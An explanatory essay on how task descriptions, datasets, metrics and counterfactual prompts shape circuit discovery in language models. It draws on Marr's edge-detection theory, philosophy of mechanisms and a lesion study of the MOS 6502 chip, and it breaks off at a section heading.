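# How task descriptions guide circuit tracing in neural networks

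## Circuits, tracing and the part a task description plays

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal computations. Developers design the training process but do not write the procedures the network learns, so researchers have to work those out afterwards. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), the researcher Chris Olah coined the name to distinguish this work from methods that only mark which parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, matter most.

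Much of the field's effort goes into finding circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers believe produces one behaviour, meaning one regular pattern in the network's outputs, such as adding two numbers correctly. Circuit discovery is any procedure, manual or automatic, that selects this subset. Circuits are meant to capture what philosophers of science have long called mechanisms. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defines a mechanism as a set of entities and activities, organised to produce or maintain a phenomenon. This definition seems to require that researchers decide which phenomenon they are explaining before they look for the parts. In practice they nearly always do. They turn a behaviour into a task, with a dataset of inputs and a way of scoring the output, and then search the network for the parts that produce the behaviour.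 It is not obvious whether they have to work in this order, or what they lose by doing so.

### How a sentence becomes a graph

Most current language models are transformers, which predict text one piece at a time. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a competent model predicts "Mary". This wording comes from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) had already made sentences of this kind well known in the field by tracing a circuit for them in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers.

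A transformer first splits the sentence into tokens, here roughly one per word. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which at the start encodes only the token and its position. Every later part of the model computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns a weight to every token so far, then copies over a transformed version of the information at the heavily weighted ones. A feedforward layer, also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the information at each position separately.

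The model computes its prediction from the residual stream at the last position, where the input token is "to". Feedforward layers cannot move information between positions, so information about "Mary" must reach the last position through at least one attention head.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer L as a sum:

h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

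Here h_0 is the encoded input, and each later term is what one layer's attention heads or its feedforward layer added. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Because the stream is a sum, the input to any late head is made up of separate contributions, one from each earlier part. A researcher can change one contribution to one later part and leave everything else alone.

This turns the model into a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and feedforward layers, together with the encoded input and the final output. An edge is a direct causal link from an earlier node to a later one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that every node in this graph has an edge from *all* earlier nodes, not just its neighbours. They also explain that altering an edge is more precise than altering a node, because it changes what one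 later node receives instead of what every later node receives.

Even GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. Each of its 12 layers has 12 heads and one feedforward layer. A head in the last layer can receive output from 144 earlier nodes through each of three separate inputs (two set the attention weights and one carries the content the head copies), so that head alone has 432 incoming edges. Nothing in this graph marks off a part that deals with names, and the same edges are there whether the input is about Mary and John or about the year 1517. A researcher who wants a small circuit therefore needs some reason to keep one edge and drop another.

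### The usual steps

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, described the routine that earlier circuit studies had followed. It begins with a behaviour that the model shows reliably. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small reliably completes the Mary-and-John sentences, scoring the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time over 100,000 examples. Researchers then build a dataset. Wang and colleagues built theirs by filling the slots in 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects.

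The metric is a number that measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. A language model outputs a raw score, or logit, for every token it might produce next, and a higher logit means a higher probability. For the running example, the usual metric is the logit of the right name, "Mary", minus the logit of the wrong name, "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56.

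The remaining ingredient is a counterfactual prompt, also called a corrupted prompt: an altered input that lacks whatever made "Mary" the right answer. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave an apple to". The grammar stays the same, and now no name is repeated. With this pair of prompts a researcher can score an edge by activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the value from another input:

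1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save all its internal values.
2. Run it on the original prompt and record the metric. Say it is 3.0.
3. Run the original prompt again, but put the saved value in place of the normal one on a single edge.
4. Record the metric again.

If the metric falls from 3.0 to 2.2, the edge scores 0.8 on this prompt. If it falls to 2.98, the edge scores 0.02 and probably has little to do with the answer. Researchers repeat this for every edge and average each edge's scores over the dataset, or estimate the scores with one of several faster algorithms.

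Patching also works in the other direction, from the original into the counterfactual run, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions can give different results. Suppose either of two heads can deliver "Mary" to the last position on its own. Disrupting one head changes nothing because the other still delivers the name, so both look useless. Restoring either one in a disrupted run brings the answer back, so both look important. If the model needs both heads at once, disrupting either one loses the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

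Researchers then keep the highest-scoring edges. According to Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, they generally take the smallest set that preserves at least 80% of the behaviour. For a different task, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, Conmy and colleagues' program kept only 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small.

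The "80%" here is a score for faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when researchers patch everything outside the circuit. Mueller and colleagues and Rai and colleagues both define it as

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

where m is the metric, G the full model, C the circuit, and "empty" the model with every part patched. Say the full model scores 3.0 on the running example, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 2.5. Then f = (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.8. Subtracting the empty circuit matters, since otherwise the circuit would get credit for the 0.5 that remains without it. The score can also rise above 1. That is not necessarily good news: some heads push *against* the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out will outperform the model it is supposed to explain.

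Wang and colleagues added two tests, completeness (the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task) and minimality (it contains nothing irrelevant). Faithfulness remains the most common of the three, but it is a weaker test than its name suggests. It is usually an average, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cautions that averages can hide failures on individual inputs. A circuit with f = 0.8 might score 0.8 on every sentence, or 1.1 on half of them and 0.5 on the rest. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that faithfulness can even rank a poorer circuit above a better one that the same method has already found. In one set of such misranked pairs, choosing the circuit with the higher faithfulness score would have reduced performance on new inputs by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

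### What the task description asserts

Researchers choose a dataset, a metric and a counterfactual before any edge has a score. Current software puts these choices in a separate module. In the toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026), a user can supply the whole task by typing the key "ioi" (indirect object identification, the technical name for the Mary-and-John task) and can pick the search method independently. Users can easily forget that the key stands for a claim about the model, called here a task-level hypothesis. It can have up to three parts: that certain inputs belong together, that a certain relation between input and output is the thing to explain, and that the computation runs through certain steps. Each part affects which edges score highest.

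The choice of inputs can determine whether an edge appears in a circuit. Suppose an edge favours whichever name comes first. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the edge helps, and patching it lowers the metric by, say, 0.6. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to", it does harm, and patching it raises the metric by 0.6. If a dataset contains only the first word order, the edge scores 0.6 and is included in the circuit. If it contains equal numbers of both, the edge's average score is zero and it is left out, although it is active in every sentence. Rai and colleagues call the standard routine "hypothesis-driven" for this reason. Averaging treats all the examples as instances of one computation, and the routine has no step that checks whether they are.

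They ran the check on this task, using variants that changed, for example, the number of people in the sentence. In three models, they compared 21 pairs of variants, testing whether the circuit found on one variant was about as faithful on the second as the second variant's own circuit. This held in both directions for only 3 pairs, in one direction for 14, and in neither for 4. A one-way result is ambiguous, because one mechanism may contain the other. The 4 pairs that failed in both directions are harder to reconcile with the idea that "sentences where the answer is the name that isn't repeated" describes a single mechanism.

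The output relation matters just as much. Suppose a head raises the logits of all names by the same amount. It has no effect on the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", because the two increases cancel. If the metric is instead the probability of "Mary", the same head appears important, because it raises "Mary" relative to every word that isn't a name. Both results are correct, because explaining why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John" is a different task from explaining why it predicts "Mary" rather than anything else, and the head contributes only to the second. Zhang and Nanda (2023) use this example in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* to argue for the logit difference. They also found that patching with probability as the metric missed one of two heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as making the correct name less likely. The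 probability of the original answer was already down to 0.03 in the counterfactual run, so a harmful head had almost no room to lower it.

The choice of counterfactual prompt also affects which task is traced. Mueller and colleagues note that if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is different from producing the right name. The trace leaves out anything the original and counterfactual prompts share, such as English grammar or the fact that a name should come next, no matter how much the model relies on it. Miller and colleagues point out more generally that the task a circuit has to perform depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model.

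That leaves the steps. Wang and colleagues described a procedure that would solve the task: find all the names so far, remove the one that appears twice, output the one that is left. A researcher who suspects these steps can design a counterfactual that disturbs one of them and spares the others. Heimersheim and Nanda list the options, which look like this for the running example:

| Counterfactual prompt | What the patching traces |
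|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, **Mary** gave an apple to | Which name is the answer, and where it stands |
| When **John** and **Mary** went to the store, **Mary** gave an apple to | Which name is the answer, but not where it stands |
| When Mary and John went to the store, **Alice** gave an apple to | Whether any name is repeated |
| When **Alice** and **Bob** went to the store, **Carol** gave an apple to | Everything that depends on the names |

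The choice strongly affects which heads patching finds. Wang and colleagues had found three heads that copy the answer to the end of the sentence. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", as in the top row, patching found one of the three. When they changed the first two names instead, nearly every version of the method found all three. They patched whole heads rather than single edges, but the result applies to edges too, since a head affects the rest of the network only through its outgoing edges. A researcher who didn't know the steps could have run the first experiment, taken its result as complete and missed the other two heads.

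### Three answers

On one view, researchers must settle the whole task description, or at least part of it, before they can trace anything. The formulas support this view, because no edge can be scored without an output for the metric, a contrast for patching and a set of inputs for the average. Conmy and colleagues add a practical reason. Researchers have explained a few very small models on all the inputs they were trained for, but this was out of reach for language models, and a circuit for a vague behaviour would be a jumble of several circuits. This view leaves unclear how little can count as a description. Barez and colleagues distinguish task-level discovery from query-level discovery, which traces the output for a single prompt. Someone who types in one sentence and asks why the model produced "Mary" has fixed an input and an output, but has not specified which other sentences belong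 with it or what the steps are.

A more modest answer is that researchers need a rough description to start with, which tracing then corrects. Conmy and colleagues report that researchers repeat the routine with a slightly different dataset until the explanation satisfies them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this a principle in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They argue that researchers should specify what they are explaining precisely enough to know what kind of organisation to look for, treat their choice of object (a neuron, a head, a circuit) as a hypothesis, and revisit that choice once they have results. This answer holds only if tracing can change the task itself, by splitting it or moving its boundaries, as well as fill in its details. That is far from guaranteed, because a routine that returns one circuit per dataset will also return one for a badly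 defined task, possibly with a respectable faithfulness score.

The network's own structure might supply the boundaries between tasks. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that humans have defined every task so far, and that the resulting circuits fit the average of a dataset well but individual inputs poorly. They suggest learning the division into tasks from the model instead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also raises the concern that a human task definition may not match the way the model divides its computation. If that is right, researchers could first find groups of inputs that the model processes alike and name them afterwards. "Indirect object identification" might turn out to be two groups, or part of a larger one. But researchers would still have to choose which inputs to sample and what to measure about them. If those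 choices largely decide which groups appear, people are still setting the boundaries indirectly.

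## Edge detection: why Marr described the task before the mechanism

Decades before anyone traced a circuit in a language model, vision scientists argued about whether to describe a task before its mechanism. By the 1970s, physiologists could record from single cells in the visual cortex, a part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. They knew that some of these cells fire most when a line or edge of a certain orientation appears in one small patch of the visual field, but they disagreed about what these cells did. Some researchers thought the cells were feature detectors, each signalling a bar or an edge. Others thought the cortex worked more like a Fourier analyser, which breaks an image into overlapping waves of different widths.

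David Marr, a neuroscientist at MIT, objected to both accounts. In *Theory of Edge Detection*, Marr and Hildreth (1980) point out that a cell tuned to bars will respond more to a bright edge than to a dim bar, so its firing doesn't show that a bar is present. They also object to the Fourier account because each cell responds only to a small patch of the image and to a fairly broad range of wave widths. Their larger complaint is that neither account gives direct information about the *goals* of early vision. They started from what an animal needs to learn from an image, derived a calculation that would supply it, and then asked whether the brain performs that calculation.

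### The calculation

An image is a grid of brightness values. Suppose one row of the grid runs from a dark surface to a light one:

10, 10, 10, 20, 50, 80, 90, 90, 90

Subtracting each value from the next gives the rate at which brightness changes, or the first derivative:

0, 0, 10, 30, 30, 10, 0, 0

It peaks in the middle of the boundary. Subtracting once more gives the second derivative:

0, 10, 20, 0, −20, −10, 0

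The second derivative is positive while the rise in brightness is speeding up and negative while it is slowing down. It changes sign halfway up, where the brightness is 50. Marr and Hildreth call this point a zero-crossing. The zeros at the two ends aren't zero-crossings, because the values there don't go from positive to negative.

Real images are harder because brightness changes at many scales at once. A photograph of a brick wall contains the grain of each brick, the lines of mortar and perhaps the shadow of a tree. Marr and Hildreth first smooth the image by replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights that fall off with distance along a Gaussian (bell curve). A narrow curve keeps the grain, while a wide one leaves only broad changes such as the shadow. They run the whole calculation separately at each width.

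Marr and Hildreth chose the Gaussian because it best meets two conflicting requirements for a smoothing filter. The filter should average only nearby points, so that edges stay where they are, and it should let through only a narrow range of scales. The uncertainty principle, the same one physicists use, limits how well any filter can do both, and only the Gaussian reaches that limit.

In two dimensions an edge can run in any direction, and taking a second derivative in every direction would require a lot of computation. Marr and Hildreth use the Laplacian, ∇², which adds the second derivative across the image to the second derivative down it and gives the same result however the edge is turned. The full function is

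∇²G ∗ I

where I is the image, G is the Gaussian, and ∗ (convolution) means applying the same weighted sum at every point. The edges are the places where the result crosses zero. The shortcut locates them accurately as long as brightness varies roughly linearly along the edge. Otherwise the crossing shifts a little to one side.

Marr and Hildreth turn to cells only after this derivation. They propose that certain cells on the path from the eye to the cortex carry the values of ∇²G ∗ I, and that some of the orientation-tuned cells in the cortex detect the zero-crossings.

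### What makes a zero-crossing an edge

So far this is arithmetic, which Marr strictly distinguished from seeing. *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* (Shagrir and Bechtel, 2014) quotes a passage from his book *Vision* (1982) where he has just described the filters and their zero values: "We have no right to call these edges". He adds that anyone who does call them edges has to give a reason.

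Marr's reason comes from physics. Brightness in an image changes because the lighting changes, as at the border of a shadow, because a surface changes its distance or orientation, or because one material reflects more light than another. These changes happen at particular places, mostly as contours, creases, scratches and marks, and rarely as ripples across a whole scene. A real edge should therefore produce a zero-crossing at the same place whether the smoothing is narrow or wide. Marr and Hildreth treat crossings at neighbouring widths as one physical change when they agree in position and orientation. If they disagree, the cause is probably more complicated, such as a shadow that falls across a sharp change of paint.

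These facts about the world affect the choice of function. Marr and Hildreth tried a filter that passes a sharply limited range of scales. The filter is mathematically sound and suits Fourier analysis, but strong edges produced extra zero-crossings alongside the true ones. An animal that relied on it would detect edges where the scene has none.

The phrase "edge detection" is imprecise, because the function finds sharp changes in brightness, which are not always the edges of objects. The edge of a shadow produces zero-crossings just as the outline of a cup does, so some later process must work out which ones mark object boundaries.

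Marr generalised this way of working into three levels of analysis. The computational level covers what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs (in decimal or binary, say) and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. For edge detection, the zero-crossings of ∇²G ∗ I and the facts about surfaces and light belong to the computational level. Whether the brain uses one filter or several directional ones is a question for the algorithmic level. Marr advised researchers to work from the top down because, according to Shagrir and Bechtel, he thought it practically impossible to work out the function by studying cells alone.

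### How scientists settle on a phenomenon

Marr advised describing the task before the mechanism, a step that philosophers of science had mostly taken for granted. They agreed that a mechanism explains a phenomenon, but Shagrir and Bechtel complain that these philosophers took their phenomena from textbooks and treated only the explanation as difficult.

In 1988 James Bogen and James Woodward distinguished phenomena from data. Data are individual records, such as one person's answers in a memory test. A phenomenon, which is what a theory explains, is a regular, repeatable kind of event, such as people's tendency to remember the last items on a list best. The logits from a single run of GPT-2 are data, and the model's tendency to complete sentences with the name that has appeared only once is a phenomenon.

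Regularity alone doesn't make something the phenomenon to be explained. When a neuron fires, the voltage across its membrane changes in a characteristic way, and the concentration of sodium inside it briefly rises. Scientists can measure both precisely. According to Shagrir and Bechtel, scientists want to explain only the voltage change, although the sodium may help them check a proposed mechanism. The biologist Stuart Kauffman argued in 1971 that organisms do many things, so a scientist has to select one before explaining how they do it, and the selection affects the explanation. Likewise, in the Mary-and-John sentence, a language model predicts "Mary", but it also predicts a noun phrase instead of a verb, and a capitalized name. Each is a regularity, and there is no reason to expect the same circuit to produce all three.

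William Bechtel and Robert Richardson added in 1993 that researchers often have to revise their choice of what to explain. Geneticists set out to explain how genes produce visible traits, such as the colour of a flower. In 1941 George Beadle and Edward Tatum, working on this problem, came to describe genes as producing enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells. The question then became how a gene makes an enzyme. Bechtel and Richardson call such a change "reconstituting" the phenomenon. If it is common, a task description written before the mechanism is known may have to be revised.

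### Three readings of the computational level

It is unclear how much the first draft of a task description should contain, because Marr never defined the computational level carefully and his interpreters disagree about it. Many take it to be just a statement of the input and output, such as light intensities and edges. Shagrir and Bechtel think this is too little, since physiologists could have said as much before Marr.

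The philosopher Frances Egan reads Marr's task description as mathematics. Her paper *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* describes a kind of explanation in which researchers show that a system computes some well-understood function, such as ∇²G ∗ I or the subtraction of two vectors. The function's definition doesn't refer to light, eyes or surroundings. Egan counts this as an advantage, because engineers already know how such functions behave and can predict the system's output for untested inputs.

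For the sentence about Mary and John, this reading would require a rule that takes a list of names and returns a name. The list (Mary, John, John) should give Mary, but the rule also has to cover lists such as (Alice, Bob, Carol), where no name is repeated. "Return the name that occurs once" allows all three answers here, while "Return an earlier name that differs from the last one" allows only Alice and Bob. The two rules give the same answer on the usual two-name sentences, so a researcher who traces a circuit on those sentences alone cannot tell which rule the model follows. Writing the function down at least reveals this ambiguity.

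In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011), Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argue that when psychologists analyse an ability into simpler abilities, they are sketching a mechanism with some of its structure left out. The sketch becomes a full mechanistic explanation once researchers fill in that structure. On this reading, a researcher should propose steps before tracing, like the ones Wang and colleagues described for the Mary-and-John sentences, and then look for a group of attention heads that carries out each step. If no group carries out one of the steps, the sketch was wrong.

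Egan objects that many good theories don't fit this pattern. For example, one model explains how the brain tracks where the eyes are pointing by supposing that it integrates, or adds up, signals about their velocity. The model is informative even though it doesn't match its quantities to particular neurons. Shagrir and Bechtel object that a description of the operations inside a mechanism already belongs to Marr's algorithmic level, whereas the computational level concerns the task and its setting. *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* suggests that the dispute may depend on whether a task exists independently of the mechanism that performs it. For circuit tracing, the answer is mixed. Any English speaker can see that "Mary" is the right completion without looking at the network's weights, but only evidence about the network can show whether it handles all such sentences as one task.

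Shagrir and Bechtel's own reading combines a function with its fit to the environment. They develop it with another of Marr's problems, how the brain matches points in the left eye's image to points in the right eye's to judge depth. Four dots in each eye allow 16 pairings, and only 4 are correct. Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed that the brain picks the set of pairings in which each dot has at most one partner and depth varies smoothly almost everywhere. These conditions work because an object is in only one place at a time and most surfaces are smooth, and nothing in the two images establishes either fact. In a world full of spiky objects, the brain could do the same computation without error and still get the depths wrong.

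The text a language model was trained on is a natural candidate for its environment, though the choice isn't obvious. A researcher who followed Shagrir and Bechtel would then have to show that choosing the other name is a good way to predict that text. Presumably it is, because people seldom give things to themselves, and when they do, writers use "himself" rather than "John". The researcher could check this by counting real sentences. The count might also change how the researcher describes the task. If "gave an apple to" usually comes before words like "her" or "the", then training rewarded something like "predict a plausible receiver", and choosing between two names is only a small, artificial part of that task.

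Egan and her critics disagree less than they suggest. Shagrir and Bechtel say she disregards the role of the environment, but she writes that computing ∇²G ∗ I would help an organism to see only in some environments, and that a full explanation has to add the relevant facts. The practical difference is timing, since someone who follows Egan can begin tracing with the function alone and consider its usefulness later.

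Shagrir and Bechtel suggest that the visual system and the scene share a mathematical structure, because brightness changes sharply at physical edges and the system computes where those changes occur. Rumana, however, argues that retinal edge detection is a misleading example of how a mechanism fits its task, and prefers the example of how barn owls locate sounds.

### Does the search suffer without it?

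Shagrir and Bechtel conclude that without an analysis at the computational level, scientists would find it harder to discover mechanisms and could give only an incomplete explanation. Their point about explanation is convincing, because a complete account of how signals travel from the retina to the cortex wouldn't by itself show why this activity has to do with edges and not with, say, colour. Their examples are more mixed on whether discovery would be harder, which depends on how research actually goes.

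Scientists spent about a hundred years trying to explain how animals generate heat. Around 1930 they recognised that heat is a waste product, which animals cannot use to do work, and they soon stopped. They turned instead to ATP, the molecule that stores the energy released from food, and to how cells make it. Heat had seemed a good phenomenon to explain because it is regular and easy to measure. A century of work on the wrong target supports Shagrir and Bechtel's advice to ask what a system's output is good for. But the discovery that ATP stores the energy was itself a discovery about the mechanism, so studying the mechanism did lead scientists to a better target, if slowly. The example also falls outside Marr's scheme by Shagrir and Bechtel's own account. They say that the question of why a computation suits its surroundings doesn't apply to processes that don't handle information, and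 making ATP is one of those.

Their other main example concerns vision, where Marr's scheme does apply. In 1983 Mortimer Mishkin, Leslie Ungerleider and Kathleen Macko described two pathways that leave the early visual cortex. One leads to the temporal lobe, and they associated it with identifying objects. The other leads to the parietal lobe, and they associated it with locating them. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale later presented evidence that this second pathway picks out possibilities for action, such as how to grasp a cup. Before this research, scientists had not separated these components of vision. Work on the mechanism had split the phenomenon in two, and the split didn't come from anybody's analysis of the task. (It isn't a clean split either, since the pathways connect at several points.)

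This suggests that tracing can repair a rough task description, but the vision scientists had an advantage that circuit researchers often lack. They could follow pathways wherever they led and then test them against more than one kind of behaviour. If they had measured only whether an animal recognises objects, and discarded every connection that didn't affect the score, they would have lost much of the second pathway and reported what remained as the circuit for vision. Circuit discovery usually works this way, with one metric and a threshold for discarding connections.

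Marr and Hildreth already knew a good deal about the mechanism of edge detection when they described the task, so their work was less top-down than its reputation suggests. They say measurements of human vision helped make a satisfactory theory possible by revealing four sizes of filter at each point in the visual field. They also drew on earlier experiments when they decided to treat different scales separately.

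Shagrir and Bechtel also fault Marr for relying on general knowledge about the physical world instead of running experiments on it. They prefer the example of the psychologist James Gibson, who studied what information the light around a moving animal contains. Researchers who followed him found that a gannet diving into the sea could judge the time to impact from how fast the image below it expands. If an image is 2 degrees wide and growing by 1 degree per second, an observer moving at a steady speed will arrive in about 2 seconds, whatever the distance. Few people would have thought of this task by reasoning alone, and an investigator who assumed that the bird must first compute its height and speed would look for the wrong mechanism.

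The philosopher John Bickle thinks that developments in neuroscience have undermined Marr's assumption that research must start at the computational level, as Drayson reports in *Marr's Levels and Ontology*. Bickle grants that Marr was right about the neuroscientists of his own day, who described cells without explaining cognition. But he argues that neuroscientists have since learned to intervene directly on cells and molecules and follow the effects through to behaviour, which gives them causal explanations without a theory of the task. Love (2015) proposes starting in the middle instead, with a model of the steps, and using it to interpret findings about the brain below and idealised accounts of the task above.

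Bickle's argument counts against requiring a full computational-level description at the start. A neuroscientist who blocks a molecule in a mouse's brain and finds that the mouse no longer remembers where it got a shock has learned something about memory, without an equation for remembering or a theory of why memory is useful. But the experiment still needs a behaviour and a way to score it, and choosing memory of a shock over everything else the mouse does is the choice Kauffman described. So the history supports a fairly weak requirement, that researchers have some behaviour to measure before they look for its causes. They waste less time if they also ask early on what the behaviour is good for, but they can leave the exact function and its steps until later.

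### The argument reaches AI

Philosophers who apply these ideas to neural networks disagree about where interpretability research starts. Budding and Zednik (2024), in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, say that it starts with behaviour. Researchers take an ability such as predicting the next word, divide it into simpler abilities, and only then look for the parts of the network responsible. Their example is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue patterns. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head uses the earlier pair to make B more likely. Researchers found such heads, first in a very small network and then in larger ones, while trying to explain how models learn from examples in their input. Removing the heads damaged that ability.

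Budding and Zednik argue that an explanation should be constrained from above by behaviour and from below by causal structure. A simple model fitted only to a network's outputs may predict them well and still be wrong about what happens inside. Studying single neurons can fail to explain the outputs, because a neuron may respond to pointy ears without influencing whether the network outputs "cat".

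Budding and Zednik also discuss causal abstraction, a method that requires much more in advance. The researcher writes down a complete set of steps and tests whether the network follows them. For example, the hypothesis might be that a network adds three numbers by first adding X and Y and then adding Z. When it computes 2 + 3 + 4, some internal value should represent 5. If the researcher replaces that value with the corresponding one from a run that began with 6 + 1, the network should output 7 + 4 = 11. This is very close to Piccinini and Craver's sketch, with each gap matched to a location in the network. The method's weakness is that somebody has to think of the steps first, and Budding and Zednik doubt that this will be feasible for something as complex as predicting the next word.

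Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, also want AI researchers to borrow from the life sciences. They recommend decomposition, which breaks a phenomenon into smaller functions, and localisation, which assigns each function to a part. In their main example, though, Chris Olah and colleagues started with the parts of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They generated pictures that activated individual neurons as strongly as possible, grouped the neurons into families by what the pictures looked like, and noticed a family that seemed to respond to curves. Then they traced the connections back to the input and found a circuit of about 50,000 parameters across five layers, in which simple line detectors combine into curve detectors.

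The researchers didn't have to specify a task for the whole network beforehand. They eventually described a phenomenon, "these neurons respond to curves", and tested it on natural images, then on artificial ones to rule out that the neurons responded only to particular curved objects. They also set the weights of a new network by hand, following their explanation, and it responded much like the original. This work is the best evidence in the philosophical literature that tracing can start from inside the network. Budding and Zednik's remark about cats illustrates its limitation. The circuit explains how certain neurons come to respond to curves, but not how much the network's final answers depend on them.

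*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* defends a larger role for behaviour without making it a rigid first step. Iwan Williams and colleagues think researchers do not have to choose between studying a model's behaviour and studying what is inside it. They are replying to a common suspicion in the field that, since many procedures can produce the same correct answers, studying a model's answers reveals nothing about its procedure. Surprising behaviour gives researchers new things to explain, and careful study of it shows which features of the behaviour an explanation has to cover. Studying behaviour remains useful once the search for parts has begun, because different procedures tend to fail in different places.

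Accuracy scores are of little use for this purpose. Williams and colleagues recommend looking at edge cases, at the pattern of a model's mistakes, and at the behavioural "signatures" of particular procedures. The two rules for Mary and John show how this could work. A researcher could give the model hundreds of sentences with three different names and see whether it ever prefers the last one. If it almost never does, the rule about names that occur once is in trouble, and no one has had to patch anything. The same researcher could add a third person to the first half of the sentence, or move the repeated name around. A model that relies on word order should stumble on some of these changes and not on others. Such tests can't show which heads do the work, but they are cheap, and they can reveal that a dataset mixes two behaviours before anyone averages over it. (Williams and colleagues also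 doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition into parts.)

None of this guarantees that researchers will revise the task once they have traced it. Hu and colleagues come closest to building revision into the method, but they want researchers to revisit the *explanatory object*, such as a head or a circuit, rather than the task. For instance, they cite evidence that the algorithm behind a behaviour can stay much the same across training and model size while the particular components change, in which case the algorithm may be a better object than the list of heads. A researcher could follow this advice, move from heads to algorithms, and never ask whether two-name and three-name sentences belong to the same task. Hu and colleagues' history of neuroscience goes further, describing how the broad question of how the brain recognises objects broke up into narrower ones about what the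 brain represents, how it transforms this information and how behaviour draws on it. That is much closer to what Bechtel and Richardson meant by reconstituting a phenomenon, but Hu and colleagues didn't make it one of their principles.

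## A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Neuroscientists find it hard to settle whether to start from the task or from the parts, because nobody has a blueprint of the brain to check the result against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a computer chip with a design that engineers understand completely. If the methods work, they should produce an account similar to the engineers' own.

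The chip was the MOS 6502. It and the nearly identical 6507 ran early machines such as the Apple I and the Atari video game console. A team called Visual6502 had stripped off the casing, photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches). In a simulation based on this map, Jonas and Kording could see the state of every transistor at every moment and alter any of them.

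The researchers used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, in place of an animal's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each. Nobody played the games, because the simulator ran too slowly and had no joystick hardware, so the chip only started up each game.

### Disabling one transistor at a time

In a lesion study, neuroscientists damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording lesioned each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, and then tried to start each game. If the chip failed to draw the first frame, they concluded that the lesion had disabled that game.

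| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| Stopped all three games | 1,560 |
| Stopped two games | 200 |
| Stopped one game | 186 |
| Stopped no game | 1,565 |

(The figures add up to 3,511, so one of them must be off by one.)

Jonas and Kording call the finding about the 186 transistors in the third row "grossly misleading", because no transistor on the chip is specialised for a game. The finding looks important because these transistors can form double dissociations, in which damage to part A disrupts behaviour X but not Y, and damage to part B disrupts Y but not X. For example, one transistor might be necessary only for Donkey Kong and another only for Space Invaders. Neuroscientists put particular trust in this pattern, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which compares methods for studying brains and networks, also rates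 it as stronger evidence than a single lesion.

The transistors do much simpler jobs, such as helping to add binary numbers. The chip's adder works like addition on paper, carrying a 1 to the next column when a column overflows. Suppose damage to one transistor makes the adder lose the carry from the fourth column to the fifth. Then 5 + 2 still comes out as 7, but 8 + 8 comes out as 0 instead of 16. If Donkey Kong is the only game that needs this carry while starting up, only Donkey Kong crashes, although all three games use the adder.

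Whether a transistor counts as a "Donkey Kong transistor" therefore depends on which sums the chip computes in a few seconds of start-up and on which other games are in the comparison. Jonas and Kording left out a fourth game, Asteroids, because it didn't reliably produce images. If they had kept it, some of the 186 transistors would probably have turned out to matter for two games.

Engineers describe the chip without mentioning games. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and goes on to the next. An instruction might add the contents of two registers, small stores that hold one byte each. The decoder then switches on the arithmetic unit. Its adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

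This description suggests a better lesion experiment. Jonas and Kording propose having the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. For example, one program could add pairs of numbers while another only copied numbers between registers. A transistor whose loss spoils the sums but not the copies is probably part of the adder, and the pattern of wrong answers would help show which column it serves. The copying program plays the same role as a counterfactual prompt in circuit tracing. Jonas and Kording kept to games because neuroscientists can't load a custom program into an animal.

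### Recordings and wiring

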